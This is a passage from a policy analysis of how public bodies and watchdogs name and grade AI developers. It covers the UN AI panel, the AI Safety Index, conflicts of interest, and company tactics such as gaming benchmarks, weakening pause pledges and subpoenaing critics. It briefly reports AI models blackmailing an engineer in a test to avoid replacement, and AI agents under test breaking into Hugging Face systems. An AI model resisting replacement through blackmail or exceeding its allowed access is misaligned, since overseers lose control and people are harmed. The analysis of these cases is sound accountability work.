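|---|---|---|---|
| FATF's lists | Member governments | Banks and investors become more cautious | Rival countries influence the listings |
| *Trafficking in Persons Report* | The US State Department | The United States can withhold some aid | Diplomats soften ratings for allies |
| National Contact Point findings | An office of one government | Investors or regulators may act | Cases are slow and findings aren't binding |
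| UN settlements database | The UN human rights office | Investors may sell their shares | It covers only one conflict |

### What has naming cost the namers?

In June 2016, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon added the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen to an annual list of forces that kill or injure children. His report attributed to the coalition about 60% of the 1,953 child casualties the UN had verified in Yemen in 2015. Four days after publishing the report, he took the coalition off the list, pending a review.

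Ban then said publicly that countries had threatened to stop funding UN programmes, which could have harmed millions of other children. Saudi Arabia denied making threats and said the casualty figures were exaggerated. The UN put the coalition back on the list in 2017, in a new section for forces taking steps to protect children, and removed it again in 2020.

If the threat was real, Ban had to weigh the credibility of one list against food and schooling for children who had nothing to do with it, which makes his decision easier to understand. A body that only publishes judgements can't be put in that position, because it has no aid programme that anyone could threaten.

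In 2025 a government punished an individual expert, Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. She published a report accusing dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir, of sustaining Israel's occupation and its war in Gaza, which she called a genocide. Israel called the report groundless and defamatory, and Palantir had already rejected her allegations in its reply to a letter from her.

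The United States imposed sanctions on her on 9 July 2025. The government objected to her work with the International Criminal Court and to the letters she had sent to American companies. Such sanctions freeze any assets a person has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them, which can make it hard to use an ordinary bank.

This case is probably relevant to members of the UN's AI panel. They are "experts on mission", the same legal status that UN rapporteurs have, and it didn't prevent the sanctions. Many of them work at universities or companies that depend on American funding, customers or computing power. The United States might never sanction a computer scientist for criticising OpenAI, but the possibility could make a panel member hesitate to do so.

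Naming also isn't always credited when a company changes its conduct. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acknowledged the newspaper's reporting. The journalists had described a specific use that Microsoft could check and stop, whereas Albanese had made a case against whole industries.

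### What would an AI body need?

An international body would first need governments' permission to name developers. That permission is unlikely to be unanimous, but it doesn't have to be. The Human Rights Council created the settlements database by majority vote, while the AI panel's founders avoided a vote altogether. A group of willing countries could also create their own body, as FATF's founders did.

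The body would then need a published standard, a chance for companies to reply, and a way for them to clear their names. FATF provides all of these to countries. An action plan might require an AI developer to publish missing test results or let in an independent tester, after which the body would remove the developer from the list. It would have to move much faster than FATF, because several generations of AI models come out in four years.

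Evidence would be harder to get. FATF's assessors can interview officials because governments have agreed to it, but no company has agreed to give an international panel similar access. The body would also need enough funders to keep operating if it lost one, and somebody to act on its findings. FATF matters because banks use its lists. Government purchasing departments or insurers might play that role in AI.

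None of this exists yet, but the UN panel could start naming companies without any new powers. It plans a brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work, in which it could cite research that already names companies.

The EU's scientific panel can get better evidence, but its alerts go to a regulator and may never become public, so the OECD's National Contact Points are the closest existing way to get a public verdict on a developer. Since 2023, the OECD guidelines these offices apply have explicitly covered how companies develop and use technology. A group whose members had been harmed by an AI system could already file a complaint.

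It would need to choose the country carefully. The American office offers mediation but doesn't decide whether a company has broken the guidelines, and China hasn't signed up to them. But the office in the country where the harm happened normally takes the lead, so a complaint about an American chatbot's effects in Britain could go to the British office, which judged Gamma. If the complaint took as long as the Gamma case, the decision would come about two years later, probably after the company had retired the model.

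## What makes a naming body credible?

A public verdict has little force unless people believe it. Scientists who advise governments on subjects such as farming, fisheries and air pollution face a similar problem. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that such advice influences decisions when people see it as scientifically sound, fair to everyone it affects, and useful to decision-makers. They warned that improving one of these qualities often damages another.

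The UN's scientific panel on AI faced this trade-off in 2026. Its July report had avoided criticising developers by name, but its next publication was about one company's accident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel released its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

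That timing made the brief useful. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version", even though it contained the panel's most pointed writing about a company. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The tests below mostly concern soundness and fairness. A naming body that fails one of them may still be right, but the company it names then has an easy excuse to dismiss its findings. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel is.

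### Who pays, and who judges?

A funder can influence a naming body by threatening to withdraw its money, or just by being someone the staff don't want to upset. The German Big Brother Awards are fairly safe from such threats because no donor provides more than a tenth of their organiser's income. The Future of Life Institute is also fairly safe from them, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

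The institute has ties to people behind two of the companies it grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the institute, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Musk's donation doesn't seem to have helped xAI, which received a failing grade. Tallinn's investment is more awkward because Anthropic ranked first. Outside reviewers set the grades, and other graders also put Anthropic at or near the top, so there is no sign that the investment affected its grade. The institute should still disclose the investment alongside the grades.

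Credibility also depends on whether the judges have conflicts of interest. The EU's scientific panel has unusually strict rules on this. Nobody can join while employed by, or under contract to, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must declare any interest that someone could reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and must update the declaration whenever anything relevant changes (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

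The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that conflicts of interest are impossible to manage because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warns that companies could successfully challenge decisions if the panel isn't objectively impartial, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case. The first claim seems too strong, since a grant to a university department is a much weaker tie than a salary. The second is a good practical reason to be strict about conflicts of interest.

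### Could an outsider check the verdict?

A company can fairly complain if it learns the standard only when it fails. Most of the indicators in the July 2026 AI Safety Index came from the December edition, so companies had about six months' warning. They couldn't know how much each indicator would count, because the reviewers chose the weights themselves. Deutsche Telekom had less warning of the German award it received in September, which was the jury's first "preventive" award.

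The UN panel hasn't explained how it chooses its subjects. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why it had picked the OpenAI incident first. They also argued that the panel's brief presented ordinary failures of security and oversight at a company as a problem with the model. They quote the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which leaves out the people who built and tested the agents.

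The brief is less one-sided than this suggests. It attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, access and controls. The panel's announcement also lists neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson but doesn't specify whose neglect, which is a serious omission for a naming body.

An outsider should also be able to repeat the judging. The best evidence on this comes from Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, whose two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time. If each scorer awarded a point in 53% of cases, which was the average final score, they would agree by chance in 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of cases. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

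κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The two scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance (a kappa of 0) and perfect (a kappa of 1) on yes-or-no questions with published wording. Letter grades that depend on each reviewer's own weighting are probably harder to reproduce.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gives its reviewers, so anyone could give the same material to seven other experts and compare the average grades. This would be fairly cheap and would help show how much the grades depend on who is on the panel.

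### Can companies reply, and does anyone correct mistakes?

The best right of reply comes before publication, as when the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their draft scores. The Future of Life Institute gave companies about six weeks to send information after they received its survey, but it describes no stage at which they see draft grades. Its reviewers also received the grading sheets on the day the staff stopped collecting evidence, so companies had no time to correct the staff's summaries.

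A two-week gap between showing a company its grade and publishing it would fix most of this. The company's reply should have a deadline so that the company can't delay the verdict indefinitely, and the naming body should publish the reply whether or not it changes the grade.

A naming body will still make some mistakes, and correcting them openly and precisely may not save its credibility if it wants money from those it judges. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in its data and published corrected rankings, which moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. A law firm later reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those leaders, denied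 this. The Bank dropped the report in 2021.

The organisers of the German awards have been less careful with their own history, as their changed account of Metro's 2003 award shows.

The United Nations described its panel's July report as a snapshot that would need revision. This caveat helps readers only if they can see what the panel changed, especially when it replaces an unedited brief about a named company.

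A verdict that is only a letter grade can pass all these tests and still give a minister or company director little to act on. The AI Safety Index is more useful when its recommendations are specific. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, which a director could propose at the next board meeting. Its advice that Mistral "engage substantively with existential safety" is much vaguer.

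### Does the UN's AI panel have conflicts of interest?

Four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN also acknowledged "conflicts", which could mean very different things. A member might once have had a research grant from a foundation that also funded a developer, which is common in a small field and probably needs only to be declared. But a member who owned shares in a developer should have no part in a brief about it.

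At least one tie to such donors was already public. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LawZero's first donors included Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Future of Life Institute also donated. There is no sign that these ties softened the brief, which raised serious questions about how developers currently train AI agents.

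Other members have ties through their jobs. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* lists a senior director at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, and a research scientist at Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The UN announced the brief without saying whether either stood aside. Including people whose employers' interests might conflict doesn't make the panel neutral.

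The United Nations requires members of its Scientific Panel on AI to disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The difficulty is who sees those disclosures. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's report contained no declarations of members' interests, and that it named the donors without giving the amounts or any conditions attached to the money. They added that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

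Tucker and colleagues compared the AI panel with three older bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues preferred the European agency's approach for AI. They also disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the AI panel. Their publisher disclosed grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the AI panel's donors.

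Nobody outside the panel seems to have clear authority to settle a conflict of interest on it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and run the panel's conflict-of-interest rules themselves. The panel's independence from the UN protects it from governments that dislike its conclusions, but also means the UN can acknowledge a conflict without changing who writes the next brief.

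Bengio would also help run rules that apply to his own ties. Tucker and colleagues proposed a standing committee that could require panel members to stand aside. A committee drawn from outside the panel could do this without having a role in the findings.

### Is the Future of Life Institute judging or campaigning?

The objection to the institute is more about its opinions than its money. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Russell told a UN conference about "big, flashing red warning lights" around the time the grades came out. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

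The Future of Life Institute says it chose the seven reviewers, who include technical and policy specialists, for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

These rules deal with employment and money better than with opinion. A researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic doesn't have a conflict of interest in the usual sense, just as a doctor who disapproves of smoking doesn't. Excluding everyone who worries about AI would also exclude many leading AI researchers. But the panel doesn't seem to include any prominent sceptic of these fears, and adding one or two would make its criticisms harder to dismiss. Russell has also served as an outside adviser to the institute, so the panel is more clearly independent of the companies than of its publisher.

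One of the institute's indicators gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. A company can therefore lose marks for refusing to join its grader's campaign. Because this is only one of 37 indicators, dropping it would have little effect on the overall grade and would remove one of the critics' best examples.

The panel's outlook probably matters most in the existential safety domain. Dropping that domain would raise OpenAI's score to about 2.4, Google DeepMind's to 2.2 and Meta's to 1.5, but Anthropic would still lead with about 2.9. The panel's outlook may therefore explain some of the index's harshness, but probably not Anthropic's lead. This check can't show whether the same outlook also influenced the other five domains.

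### Does the index penalise open models?

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Businesses that download its models decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need.

The indicators support a small part of this complaint. One covers whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training of the model), which is very hard once people have the model on their own machines. Watermarks are harder to enforce for the same reason. Four benchmarks may also understate the safety of a model that customers would normally run with extra filters. The index has no indicator specifically for releasing a model's weights, although one on supporting outside safety research considers access to models. A company can therefore lose marks for being open and gain few in return.

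But those six indicators all belong to the current harms domain, and most of the other 31 have little to do with openness. A company with open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities before release. Testing arguably matters more for an open-weight model, because the company can't recall the model after release. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

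If the panel had graded Mistral as generously on current harms as it graded Anthropic, Mistral would have received a B- in that domain, which corresponds to a score below 3.0. Even if Mistral's original score in the domain was zero, its overall score would rise by less than 3.0 / 6 = 0.5, from 0.33 to under 0.83. Mistral would get a D- instead of an F and still be behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, so the complaint can't explain most of its poor result.

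Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a better criticism, because the index doesn't measure concentration of power. It would justify adding an indicator, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a safety framework. Mistral ignored the institute's survey, where it could have explained how its customers make the models safer.

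### Does the index treat Chinese companies fairly?

Chinese companies publish less about safety, partly because Chinese law has them report to the regulator rather than the public. A company that offers a public chatbot in China may have to file a security assessment with the authorities, whereas California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A Chinese and a Californian company could therefore both obey the law, but reviewers could read only the Californian company's document.

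The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by including a briefing on Chinese regulation in its grading sheets. Yi Zeng can offer a perspective from Beijing, but he is the only reviewer based in China. Three of the others work in the United States, two in Canada and one in Britain. None works in the EU, where the company that came last is based.

The briefing should make reviewers less likely to mistake silence for negligence. But companies don't always obey the law, so giving them full credit for being under strict regulation would be too generous. On existential safety, the reviewers were less generous and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". That is harsh on companies whose government expects to set the rules, though it is reasonable if the reviewers are judging whether a company has its own plan.

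Evidence that doesn't depend on publication would help more than a longer briefing. The institute could ask companies to show that they have filed what the law requires, and give more weight to tests that anyone can run on both Chinese and American models. Z.ai answered the July survey, so at least one Chinese company is willing to cooperate.

### How close to industry should the experts be?

Strict rules about industry ties can deprive a panel of some expertise, because many of the people who know most about training frontier models work for the companies that build them. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, and separate councils would gather advice from companies and civil society. Robert Trager,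 who directs the initiative, has since joined the Future of Life Institute's review panel.

In a working group of six, three people could block any majority against the companies. The cap would be safer as a share of the group, and safer still if nobody could work on findings about their own employer or its competitors.

Experts outside the companies have ties too. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how the British government planned to award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The government cited his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report as one reason. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl worries that each role could follow its own rules without anyone checking how the roles fit together. These ties are to governments and research funders, so they would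 matter more if Bengio were judging British AI policy than if he were judging OpenAI.

A naming body could draw on company staff's expertise without losing much independence by treating them as witnesses. They could explain how a test works and point out factual mistakes, but they wouldn't vote or choose the wording. Former staff could be judges, since they would know enough to recognise a misleading answer. The EU's ban on working for a provider covers candidates only from the time they apply, so it doesn't exclude former staff whose other interests are acceptable.

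The table applies the six tests to an award, a scorecard, a company's council and a UN panel.

| Test | German Big Brother Awards | AI Safety Index | Meta's Oversight Board | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | Mostly members and donors, none of them dominant | A campaigning nonprofit with a very large past donation | Meta, through a separate trust | Three governments and a private fund, with no amounts in the July report |
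| Who judges, and what ties do they declare? | Five named experts, mostly campaigners, with affiliations on the website | Seven named experts, whom the institute says have no conflicts | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the rest | 40 members who must disclose interests, with no declarations in the July report |
| Did the criteria come first? | Only in broad terms | Mostly, but not the weights | Yes, Meta's published content rules | No published method for choosing subjects |
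| Could another team repeat the result? | It could check many of the facts, but not the choice of winner | It could reuse the evidence, but not see individual grades | It could check the published reasoning | It could check the cited research, but not how members settled disagreements |
| Can companies reply? | Winners can respond at the ceremony or afterwards | Through a survey, but not to draft grades | Meta explains its decisions to the board and answers its recommendations | No published procedure for companies |
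| Does it correct errors openly? | Poorly in Metro's case | No published corrections procedure | A public tracker covers Meta's responses, not the board's errors | It promises revisions, but not a list of changes |

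## How do companies resist, game or ignore a bad judgement?

Even when a verdict is fair and well documented, fixing the fault is often the company's most expensive response. Companies have found cheaper ones, and some of these are very costly for the critic.

### Not answering

The easiest response is to ignore the graders' questions. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral ignored the survey for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and xAI doesn't seem to have explained why it stopped answering. Mistral did dispute its grade, but through the news site Axios.

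A company that ignores the survey loses marks, because answering it is one of the ten information sharing indicators. If reviewers weight the ten equally and give an A (4.0) for answering and an F (0) for not answering, a response adds 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have raised xAI from 0.65 to about 0.72, just above the 0.7 needed for a D-.

The survey also had 16 questions about whistleblowing, where little information is public. Not answering loses marks for a company with good practices but may benefit one with bad practices. To remove that incentive, graders have to score silence no higher than the worst honest answer.

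Scoring unanswered questions as zero is unfair to a company that behaves well but has no staff free to answer them. A naming body could publish a range instead. Suppose a scorecard has ten questions, and a company passes four of the six that outsiders can check but doesn't answer the four they can't. Its true score is between 40% and 80%. Ranking companies by the lower figure while publishing both would push them to answer without accusing them of anything unproven.

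### When disclosure costs marks

A scorecard that relies on disclosure can penalize the company that discloses the most. After OpenAI disclosed how late its outside testing began, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. A rival that tested just as late but didn't disclose it would have avoided that criticism.

Press coverage can make this worse. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and the story made headlines around the world. A month later Anthropic published a similar test of several companies' models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. The early headlines were about Claude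 because Anthropic had looked for the problem and published what it found.

Graders can credit a company for disclosing a fault, separately from any penalty for the fault itself. The institute did something like this when it praised Alibaba Cloud for revealing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But running the same test on every company works better, because then no company stands out merely for having tested its models.

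### Documents that change nothing

A company can also publish a document that satisfies an indicator without changing its behaviour. xAI's safety framework contains danger thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. It called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Meta's whistleblowing policy is a more disputed case. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, probably the one with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting the memoir. Meta called the book false and defamatory and said it had fired her for poor performance.

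Meta could argue that the policy and the agreement cover different things, since the agreement didn't stop her from testifying to the US Senate a month later. But an employee thinking of reporting a danger will probably pay more attention to what happened to her than to the policy.

Naming bodies can test models directly to avoid being misled by paper compliance, but companies can game tests too. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the model-comparison website Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta said it routinely tries out custom variants, and it had disclosed that the first version was experimental. Arena replied that Meta should have made this clearer.

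This contest measured ability, but a developer could do the same with a safety test. Testers should therefore buy access as ordinary customers do, preferably anonymously.

### How did the pause pledges change?

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever a model's abilities outgrew its safety measures, regardless of what anyone else did.

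Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, says Anthropic will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed*). *Time* magazine described the condition a little differently, reporting that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

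On either account, the new promise is much harder to break, because it depends on whether executives believe they are winning, which outsiders can't easily establish. Under the old one, outsiders could at least try to check whether a model had crossed a published threshold and whether the promised safeguards were in place.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the less careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.
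- Tests of dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had been slow to act.
- Some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help.

Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Under Version 3, outsiders can therefore inspect the company more easily, but they have a harder time holding it to a pause.

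The argument about competitors has some force, and the chair of the institute that grades Anthropic partly accepts it. Max Tegmark told Krishan that companies that stop outright will "get their lunch eaten by their competitors", so he wants binding standards for everyone. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise as that situation approached.

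OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely".

A company can also word a promise so narrowly that a terrible outcome doesn't break it. Anthropic bans the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but not for helping people choose targets. After reports linked its technology to a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. Nong objects that these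 limits cover uses rather than outcomes. But the limits have some substance, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use.

Naming bodies can respond by archiving every version of a promise and publishing the old and new wording side by side. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, already tracks changes to their safety policies. A scorecard could add a column for promises withdrawn since the last edition, so that improvements elsewhere don't hide them. It would still need to score companies that weakened a promise above those that never made one, because otherwise a company would be safest promising nothing.

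### Disputing the method

Amazon disputed the audit that found its software misjudged the gender of nearly a third of darker-skinned women. In January 2019 it said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version, and that guessing gender uses different technology from matching a face to a police database. It also said police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. According to Amazon, its own test of a newer version found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

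Some of Amazon's objections were right. The audit didn't measure how often police would match the wrong person, and the researchers ran their test in August 2018, before Amazon's latest update, so the software could have been badly biased then and much better by January. But Amazon's argument about confidence thresholds depended on customers following its advice, and a sheriff's office in Oregon told Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold at all. More than two dozen AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, publicly defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

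A critic can often settle such a dispute by asking the company which version it considers fair, running the same test on that version and publishing both results. If the company refuses to name one, its complaint about the version is much less convincing. This doesn't work for a panel's opinion, which is one reason companies will probably find a letter grade easier to dispute than an error rate.

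### Suing the critic

Elon Musk's X Corp sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on X, in July 2023. X accused CCDH of collecting data unlawfully, breaking the platform's terms of service and running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X didn't sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the research was false.

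A federal judge dismissed X's suit against the non-profit CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The judge wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). He relied partly on a California law that lets courts quickly throw out suits meant to silence critics. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting CCDH, explains that he also found X hadn't shown the kind of loss that federal computer law covers, such as damage to its data or computers.

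X appealed, and at a hearing in autumn 2026, apparently on 30 September, the judges seemed sceptical of its arguments. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. CCDH has been winning, but it has spent more than three years in litigation.

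The California law also can't protect critics from companies that sue elsewhere. X is suing Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, in Ireland over an article that X considers defamatory. A California judge had blocked the suit, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Media Matters had already laid off staff in 2024, and its president partly blamed its legal battles.

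### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI put legal pressure on its critics without suing them. Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. At least seven had received one by mid-October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

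One recipient was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. OpenAI asked whether Musk funded the group, but it also wanted details of every other donation and all documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said he would happily have answered the question about Musk. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), he pointed out that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. The Midas Project had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so handing over everything could have exposed its sources.

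Encode, which had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53, received a request for its communications about the law. The Future of Life Institute and Tegmark personally also received subpoenas, a few weeks after the institute gave OpenAI a C. The timing doesn't show that the grade was the reason, and OpenAI answered the institute's survey again in 2026.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know whether he or other competitors were behind its critics. He noted that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and said that sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations",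 as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The question about funding was legitimate, especially for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken money from Musk in 2015. It's much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state law to defend itself against Musk. In August 2025 a judge said she was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek, after seeing the scope of its requests. A magistrate judge then blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

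Some of OpenAI's staff objected. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that the company shouldn't do things that make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Johnston avoided handing over everything, but when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He told Field that being uninsurable was "another way of constraining speech".

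A naming body should therefore buy legal insurance before it publishes its first verdict. Small groups could also pay into a shared defence fund, or find lawyers in advance who will work for free, as Encode's did. Publishing a full list of donors would remove the best excuse for a broad subpoena. Routinely deleting confidential notes that are no longer needed would leave a group with less to hand over, but it should stop deleting them once a legal demand looks likely.

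### Cutting off information

Critics outside a company depend on people inside it, so cutting off contact between them may do the most lasting harm. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

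*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't specify what the researchers had done.

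Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers said in a public letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

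Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who tells an evaluator something useful about a safety failure might also break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some secrets, and a company can't let every employee decide which ones matter. But the remaining staff don't know exactly what they may disclose, so the cautious ones will probably tell evaluators less. The three researchers feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement at the company.

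The firings came after METR had published its report, so they are more likely to affect the next investigation, when employees have to decide how fully to answer an evaluator's questions.

Before an investigation starts, companies and evaluators could agree on protected channels for staff to talk to the evaluator. The contract could name the staff who may take part, list the subjects they may discuss without asking a manager, and send confidentiality disputes to somebody outside the company. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. Staff who want to raise concerns can also get help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advised the Future of Life Institute on judging whistleblowing policies.

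### Can shaming make a company worse?

Political scientists have found that shaming a government can strengthen its resistance. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argued that leaders can gain support at home by defying foreign critics, particularly those from rival countries. Jack Snyder argued in *Backlash Against Human Rights Shaming* (2020) that when outsiders condemn a practice that a group associates with its identity, its members may feel that the critics despise all of them. They become angry instead of ashamed, and their leaders can use that anger.

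Who delivers the criticism therefore matters a great deal. Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) studied a UN process in which governments review one another's human rights records. They found that governments were more likely to accept recommendations from their friends, but that friends also criticised them less harshly.

These findings apply only loosely to companies. Citizens may rally behind their country, but most chatbot users feel no such loyalty to the company that makes it and can switch to another. A board can also replace a chief executive whose defiance is losing the company money. The employers in Johnson's study seem to have responded to a neighbour's bad press by fixing their own workplaces rather than rallying against the regulator.

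The theory fits better where a founder has firm control and a devoted following. In November 2023, after advertisers left X over his endorsement of an antisemitic post, Musk used an obscenity on stage to tell them he didn't want them back. When Reuters asked xAI about Grok's sexualised images, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Many of Musk's admirers enjoy this defiance, so a failing safety grade may do him little harm with them and could even help. But xAI was less defiant towards regulators, who could punish it, and restricted the image feature after they got involved.

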